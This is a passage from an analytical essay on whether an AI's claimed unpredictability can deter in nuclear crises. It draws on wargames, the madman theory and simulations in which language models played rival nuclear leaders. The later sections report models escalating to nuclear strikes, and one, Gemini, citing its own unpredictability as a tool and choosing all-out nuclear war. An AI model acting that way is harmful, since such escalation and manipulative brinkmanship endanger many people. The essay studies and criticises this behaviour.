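The negative results are no more reliable. CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but its games compared groups that knew the rival's AI capabilities with groups that did not. No group faced a rival without AI, so the games could not measure the effect of having it. CSIS recommends adding a version with no AI, more players and more people from outside the United States.

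The players' discussions may be more useful than the statistics. Some worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse. Others thought that striking Purple's decision-support systems might slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Players in both groups wanted to send in more surveillance but feared that it might look like preparation for an attack. The informed group realised that it was signalling to Purple's software as well as its leaders, and software trained on past deployments may misclassify a signal that a diplomat would understand.

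### Drones that sent no message

A more recent game tested autonomous weapons as a show of resolve. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes the two-day game, which the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, held in November 2025. Former officials and outside experts played the American and Chinese sides in a crisis over Taiwan. The American team had long-range underwater drones that AI controlled while they were out of contact. The team began by trying to "flood the zone" with drones and other forces to deter escalation.

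Beijing's plans did not change. The drones were hard to detect, which made them useful for surveillance and ambushes but poor for signaling. When the Americans wanted to show the world what China was doing, other equipment took better pictures. The Chinese team destroyed drones with little fear of escalation because no one was aboard.

The drones' ambiguous ownership weakened them as a warning and didn't protect the Americans from blame. After a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship, something, apparently a torpedo or an underwater drone, blew up the frigate. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved and escalated sharply.

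This agrees with RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better. Albacore, which develops underwater drones, paid for the game and gave technical advice, but the disappointing findings on deterrence hardly served its interests. The game is weaker evidence about autonomy itself, because it did not cover how anyone would authorise individual lethal attacks, and remotely controlled drones that were equally hidden and uncrewed might have failed as signals for the same reasons.

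A tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution pointed to a different use of signalling. It simulated a crisis in the South China Sea around 2030 involving large numbers of American and Chinese drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the experts who played it concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt clear safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused. Existing rules are often written for crewed craft and may, for instance, require lookouts. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably programme its drones to follow such rules anyway.

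Such rules would mainly make accidents less likely. They could also make a deliberate signal easier to read, because an opponent who knows how drones normally behave can tell when their owner has changed something. But a government that wants to exploit the danger of a collision would have less of it to exploit.

### What a game can measure

A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how they reach their decisions. It contrasts exploratory games with analytic games, which researchers design like experiments and run many times to test a hypothesis. RAND's exploratory game is useful for showing that the idea of signalling with an autonomy setting occurs to people under pressure. Wong recalled Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

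A wargame can't show how often the signal would work or misfire. If a game is played once and escalates by accident, the usual 95% confidence interval for how often it would do so runs from 2.5% to 100%. A thousand plays would give only the frequency in the game, which depends on the rules. Lamparth and colleagues wrote the misfire into their script, and CSIS did the same with Purple's escalation. In *Aquatic Tiger*, different referees could have changed the course of the war. The referees judged that individual drones would do limited damage, and the American team's account later suggested that this undervalued drones in large numbers.

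A game with two live teams could test the signal more directly. Whenever one team switched its weapons to automatic fire, both would privately write down the chance of war if the receiving team crossed the line and the chance if it held back. If the sender meant the switch as a promise to retaliate, it should put the first chance close to certainty and leave the second almost unchanged. If it meant to create a shared risk, it should give a lower figure for the first and admit that it could not predict the outcome. The receiver's figures would show which of these meanings it had understood, if either.

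Sample size is again the obstacle, because detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in how often the receiver backs down would take about 90 plays with the switch and 90 without it. With teams the size of those in the 2024 study, that would require about 1,600 experts, or fewer if some agreed to play more than once.

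## Testing a claim that one's AI is unpredictable

The RAND players who switched their weapons to autonomous fire wanted to make their response look more certain. A government could instead argue that its opponents should be careful because nobody knows what its AI will do. This sounds like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but "unpredictable" can mean at least three things, which affect an opponent very differently.

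### Who can't predict what

The owner may know what the system will do while the opponent doesn't. Suppose the guarantor announces that an AI now controls its response to an attack on the border province, but won't say how it has set the AI up. Schelling would have called this a secret rather than a risk, because he required the threatener to be unsure too. The secret may still deter the challenger for a while. In the running example, the challenger would gain 1 from taking the province and lose 9 in a nuclear war, so if it puts the chance of war at 25%, it expects −1.5 from attacking and holds back. But the guarantor chose the settings, and it would lose 20 in a war over a province worth 1 to it. A challenger that considers this may put the chance of war at 2%, which makes attacking worth 0.8.

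The guarantor's silence about how its AI is set to respond is also some evidence that the AI won't retaliate. A guarantor whose AI was set to retaliate would want the challenger to know. It might still hide the details to protect the system from sabotage, but a guarantor whose AI will do nothing has more to gain by keeping quiet.

Alternatively, neither side may know what the system will do after an attack. Suppose it has a 15% chance of starting a nuclear war if the challenger attacks and a 1% chance if the challenger complies. The challenger's expected payoff is then −0.5 from attacking and −0.09 from complying, so it complies. This uncertainty can be a form of manufactured risk, and the guarantor's expected payoff is 0.79 if deterrence holds.

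The owner of Schelling's roulette box can't predict the next spin but knows exactly how likely each result is. An owner who knows nothing about its AI's odds can't tell whether the chance of an accidental launch is below 4.8%, the level above which protecting the province isn't worth the danger. If the owner ran about 60 realistic simulations of a crisis in which the challenger complied, and none produced a launch, it could be 95% confident that the chance is below 4.8%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300. Unpredictability is therefore useful only after an attack, and the system has to be dependable while the challenger complies.

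The system's behaviour may also vary regardless of what the opponent does. If the chance of war is 15% either way, complying is worth −1.35 to the challenger and attacking −0.5, so it attacks. Making the system more dangerous doesn't create a gap between the response and accident probabilities. Even if the challenger complied, the guarantor's expected result would be −2.15.

| What "unpredictable" means | Chance of war after an attack | Chance of war after compliance | Value of attacking | Value of complying | The challenger |
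|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner knows, and the challenger fears the worst | 25% (believed) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | Complies |
| Only the owner knows, and the challenger suspects a bluff | 2% (believed) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Attacks |
| Neither knows, but an attack raises the risk | 15% | 1% | −0.5 | −0.09 | Complies |
| The risk ignores what the challenger does | 15% | 15% | −0.5 | −1.35 | Attacks |

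A machine that was certain to start a war on a set date, whatever anyone did, would be predictable and would deter nobody, so the trouble in the last row isn't really unpredictability.

### The madman strategy

Strategists have had a version of this argument about leaders. In March 1959 Ellsberg gave another lecture in Boston, "The Political Uses of Madness", in which he distinguished two kinds of madness, quoted by McManus (2019) in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. A leader may have strange values, such as not minding the losses of war, and pursue them rationally. Or a leader may be unpredictable, so that opponents think he is "at least 1% likely to do anything".

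Even a 1% chance of nuclear war can be enough to deter an opponent. But a leader who might do anything might also attack an opponent who has given in, so the opponent faces the same 1% risk whether or not it gives in. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice for Washington.

Nixon reportedly gave the strategy its name. He wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that he had his hand on the nuclear button, and that "we can't restrain him when he is angry". In October 1969 he ordered a secret worldwide alert of American nuclear forces, which included flights by B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons. He meant for Soviet intelligence to notice and for Moscow to press North Vietnam to settle the war. No settlement followed, and Nixon ended the alert that month. Flying bombers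 with nuclear weapons created some real danger, but Moscow only had to wait for it to end.

McManus also distinguishes madness limited to a particular issue or provocation from madness that affects everything a leader does. She expects a reputation for extreme views on one issue to help most, because the opponent can give way on that issue and expect to be left alone. A reputation for lashing out when provoked may also help. Leaders who seem extreme about everything, or liable to attack on a whim, should do worse, since their opponents would face either endless demands or an attack they could not prevent by complying. For an AI, the second meaning of unpredictability corresponds closely to the leader who lashes out when provoked, and the third to the leader who may attack on a whim.

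McManus's example of limited extremism is Hitler in 1938. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called him "half mad" shortly before they met, but afterwards told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. In her account, British officials thought Hitler had extreme aims but hoped they went no further than uniting Germans, and this was crucial to their decision to let him take the Sudetenland. Hitler gained from looking extreme and fairly predictable. McManus uses four such cases to show that her theory is plausible and does not claim that they prove it.

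She also expects unpredictability to be less useful than a known willingness to fight, because some opponents would back down from certain war but not from a possible one. In the running example, a 15% risk deters a challenger that would lose nine times what it hopes to gain. It does not deter one that would lose only four times what it hopes to gain, because that challenger will accept any risk up to 20%.

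The larger-scale evidence is mixed. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and compared them with the record of international disputes. She found that such a reputation harmed general deterrence. In crises it was sometimes harmful, but perhaps helpful under certain conditions. Her analysis suggests that the harm comes from a commitment problem, in which opponents don't believe the leader's promises to leave them alone.

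*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) is more favourable to the strategy. In five survey experiments, Schwartz, who later ran the British surveys with Horowitz, found that a leader who seems mad gains a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but suffers significant political damage at home. This may be compatible with McManus's result, since a survey measures the reaction to a particular threat, while McManus's data also cover years in which opponents could prepare for the next threat.

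Unpredictability still appeals to some leaders. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump told the *New York Times* that "we need unpredictability", and Latham (2026) wrote in January that the White House seemed to regard erratic behaviour as a strategic asset. These remarks were about leaders, but an argument quoted by Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, applies to software too. If a leader might do something crazy whether or not others please him, they may as well ignore him. To succeed, a madman "has to be clever", acting crazy when others defy him and accommodating when they don't.

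### Why is it still switched on?

A country can usually switch off an unpredictable AI, unlike its president's temper, so an opponent may ask why it leaves the AI running.

The owner may not know about the fault, in which case it can't be using the fault as a threat. It may know but be unable to remove the AI without blinding its air defences, which would make the danger more believable. Or it may be leaving the AI on deliberately, in which case the opponent can try to outlast it.

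Suppose the 15% risk of war after an attack is spread evenly over a month. Once the province has fallen, leaving the AI on exposes the guarantor to an expected loss of 3, while switching it off limits the loss to the province. The guarantor might leave it on for a few days, hoping the challenger withdraws. But if it switches the AI off within a day, the total risk is about 0.5%, and attacking was worth 0.95 to the challenger. The threat works only if the guarantor can't switch the AI off, or takes so long to do it that the accumulated risk makes attacking not worthwhile for the challenger.

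Researchers can also copy software and test it thousands of times, which they cannot do with a leader. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose experiment appears below, suggest that knowing which AI models an adversary uses may make its decisions easier to predict. If a government builds its system on a commercial model, its opponent may have been running the same model for months. The opponent would not have the government's instructions or data, but it could learn something about how likely the system is to respond in a given way.

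### The best case for an unpredictable AI

*AI Arms and Influence*, a 2019 essay by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, makes a good argument for the claim. It begins with a self-driving car that Jaguar Land Rover tested with large cartoon eyes on the front, which turned to look at pedestrians. According to Payne, the eyes were meant to make people slightly unsure that the car would stop. If everyone knew that such cars always stopped, people would step into traffic whenever they liked. A little doubt keeps them on the pavement, and Payne concludes that brinkmanship sometimes brings stability.

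Payne then imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine", a military AI that can escalate a conflict by itself, built because both sides can move faster than people can decide. Once its owner turns it on and can no longer intervene, it may or may not escalate. He thinks this should make enemies pause before they provoke it. Since nobody can see how modern AI reaches a decision, the owner can't predict the machine much better than the enemy can, which meets Schelling's requirement that the threatener be unsure too.

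The car shows that a little doubt can be useful, but the doubt its eyes create isn't justified. Payne says the car will protect the pedestrian no matter what, so it is a bluff of the first kind. Its makers don't need any real danger and can keep the probability of an accident very low, whereas the Universal Schelling Machine has to be dangerous.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) supports the claim by arguing that a leader who backs down from a machine may lose less face than one who backs down from a rival, because the crisis is less of a test of will. This resembles the political excuse that may have influenced the British MPs. If so, an unpredictable AI could make it easier for a leader to comply, as well as making an attack riskier.

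Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) makes a related argument that AI may add to the fog of war rather than reduce it, because militaries can use it to deceive enemy sensors. An attacker that can't tell real missile launchers from decoys can't be confident of destroying them all. This uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed can strengthen deterrence even if the defender's AI is completely obedient. The argument therefore gives little support to a government that says it can't predict what its AI will do.

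Payne himself points to a serious limit, which is that fear of the machine is useful only if the other side hasn't switched on a similar one. If two systems each have an independent 15% chance of turning a clash into war, the combined chance is about 28%, but machines don't feel fear and no leader can act on the risk. Payne compares this to two cars racing towards each other after both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels.

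Johnson is also negative overall. He expects AI to add chance to crises through speed, disinformation and technical failure, but he thinks the danger outweighs any likely gain in bargaining. He acknowledges that his argument, like much of Schelling's, is mostly deductive.

### What the owner gives up

A guarantor that finds a fault in its AI has a reason to fix it, because fewer accidents make the system safer to own and give the challenger more reason to comply. Its engineers should therefore start by removing the faults that appear in peacetime. But if they also make the AI equally obedient after an attack, the guarantor is left with an ordinary threat. A guarantor that relies on unpredictability has to tell its engineers to leave the AI unpredictable after an attack, and its opponent has to believe that the next software update won't change that.

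Allies may be more alarmed than the owner, because they share the danger without controlling the machine. Suppose the province is worth 1 to the ally too, but the ally would lose 50 in a war because the fighting would begin on its territory. It would accept at most about a 2% chance of an accident, less than half of what the guarantor can tolerate. It might prefer to lose the province, or at least insist on a switch of its own. Voters at home could object for similar reasons. Schwartz's finding that seeming mad hurts a leader domestically is about people, not machines, but there is little reason to expect voters to be more relaxed about a nuclear-armed machine that its makers didn't understand.

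The opponent may also decide that destroying the system is safer than living with it. A 2% monthly chance of disaster adds up to about 38% over two years, giving a complying challenger an expected loss of 3.5. A sabotage operation with a 30% chance of starting the war gives it an expected loss of only 2.7, if the operation permanently removes the danger whenever it doesn't start the war. McManus finds the same motive among opponents of leaders who seem generally mad. If these opponents think a fight is coming anyway, they may want it before the leader gets stronger. Secure missiles on submarines don't remove this temptation, because the attacker would target the AI, not the guarantor's whole arsenal.

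Finally, the owner finds it harder to promise restraint. It can say that nothing will happen if the challenger withdraws, but it has just said that it can't predict what its AI will do. Johnson similarly argues that software and machine speed will make it harder to signal resolve and restraint at the same time. Even governments with full control of their forces struggle to give such assurances. The economist Sandeep Baliga, quoted by Kellogg Insight, says North Korea has noticed that Libya gave up its nuclear programme and that its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was later killed.

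The owner can reduce this problem by limiting what the AI controls. If the AI controls only weapons near the border, and the owner can show that it has disconnected the AI once the troops leave, the challenger has something to gain from leaving. But the owner could also disconnect the AI after an attack to prevent retaliation.

### Simulated crises between language models

Researchers can now watch AI systems try the madman strategy on each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a paper with the same title as his essay, Payne (2026) had three commercial language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models publicly announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions,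 and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions had a 5–15% chance of going further than the model had chosen, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that roughly matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Turns that cited unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Games won against the other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
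| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Payne nicknamed Gemini "the madman". In its written reasoning, Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability a tool, and it was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It also won the fewest games. Claude did better with a more selective approach. It usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. This pattern fits McManus's theory that limited madness works better than general madness.

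The evidence is thin, however. Each model played only 12 games, so a difference between eight wins and four could easily be luck. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as "known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing", so some of the madman language came from there. The briefing can't explain all of that language, because all three models played that leader in some games and GPT-5.2 never cited unpredictability as a strategy.

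GPT-5.2 was the most surprising player. Without a deadline, its most aggressive action in a typical game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it won none of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and it won three-quarters of its games. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In two games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings shortly before an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes in one game and only a final warning in the other, but the accident rule escalated both choices.

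GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline worked as a surprise but not as a deterrent, because Gemini had no advance information about the danger, which would have given it a reason to back down. A tendency to escalate can win a battle while hidden, but it can prevent one only if the opponent is aware of it beforehand.

Threats in general worked poorly. Opponents de-escalated after only 27% of the 285 explicit conditional threats, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a player that made a concession lost territory to a more aggressive opponent and could still be attacked on the next turn. Complying made a player very little safer, so the games were a poor test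 of whether an unpredictable opponent can make others comply.

### Unpredictable, or sensitive to instructions?

Panda and Reddie (April 2026), two specialists in nuclear wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that people are misinterpreting such results, because games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They attribute the escalation to the models' training on public writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. They add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

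If Panda and Reddie are right, the models escalate for a fairly predictable reason. League and Dawson (2026) propose a different one in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the two sides avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides avoided both war and demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

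This is the closest thing to a replication of Payne's study, but not a strict one. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from his in both its goals and its format. They say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose keeping to one model and one scenario while varying the goals and the format separately over a few hundred runs.

Payne's scenarios support their suspicion. In one of those with a deadline, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could finish preparing, and in another that they had to consider all options. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He also describes Gemini's swings as a response to circumstances rather than as randomness, which doesn't fit the nickname well.

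AI models' decisions also have some real randomness. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran the same prompt again. In another study it cites, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

These studies provide clearer evidence that an AI's behavior depends on its instructions than that it is unpredictable. The difference matters because the owner writes the instructions. If an AI escalates when its owner tells it to win, an opponent who can't see the instructions may be unsure what will happen, but the owner largely knows. The AI is then unpredictable in the first sense, because the owner is keeping the instructions secret. If small changes of wording have effects that the owner can't foresee, the owner is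 unsure too, but this gives it no leverage unless the danger also depends on what the opponent does.

League and Dawson mention an AI that hardly responded to circumstances. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the imaginary world. They think the model was reciting history. France's behaviour was completely predictable, but Russia would still have wasted its money if it had tried to buy peace.

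An owner could test its system by keeping the instructions fixed and running the same crisis 100 times with an attack and 100 times without one. Suppose the system escalates to nuclear war in 15 of the runs with an attack and one of the runs without. The true response probability is probably between 9% and 24%, and the accident probability could still be as high as 5%, slightly more than the guarantor can accept. The owner should then repeat the test with different wording, languages and deadlines. If those changes affect the results more than the attack does, the system is mainly responding to something other than the opponent. All three of Payne's models now have successors, so an owner would have to test the version it uses and repeat the tests after each update.

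### Questions to ask about the claim

1. Can the owner predict the system's behaviour, even roughly? If so, treat the claim as a secret or a bluff, and ask what the owner would have chosen.
2. How much more likely is disaster if the opponent attacks than if it complies? If nobody can give even a rough answer, there is no basis for saying that the system deters.
3. How does the opponent know about the danger before it decides?
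4. Could the owner switch the system off after an attack, and how quickly?
5. Why hasn't the owner fixed it, and would an update end the threat?
6. What would make the opponent safe again, and could it see that this had happened?
7. Would the opponent or an ally be better off getting rid of the system than living with it?
8. Do the tests vary the opponent's behaviour, or only the instructions?
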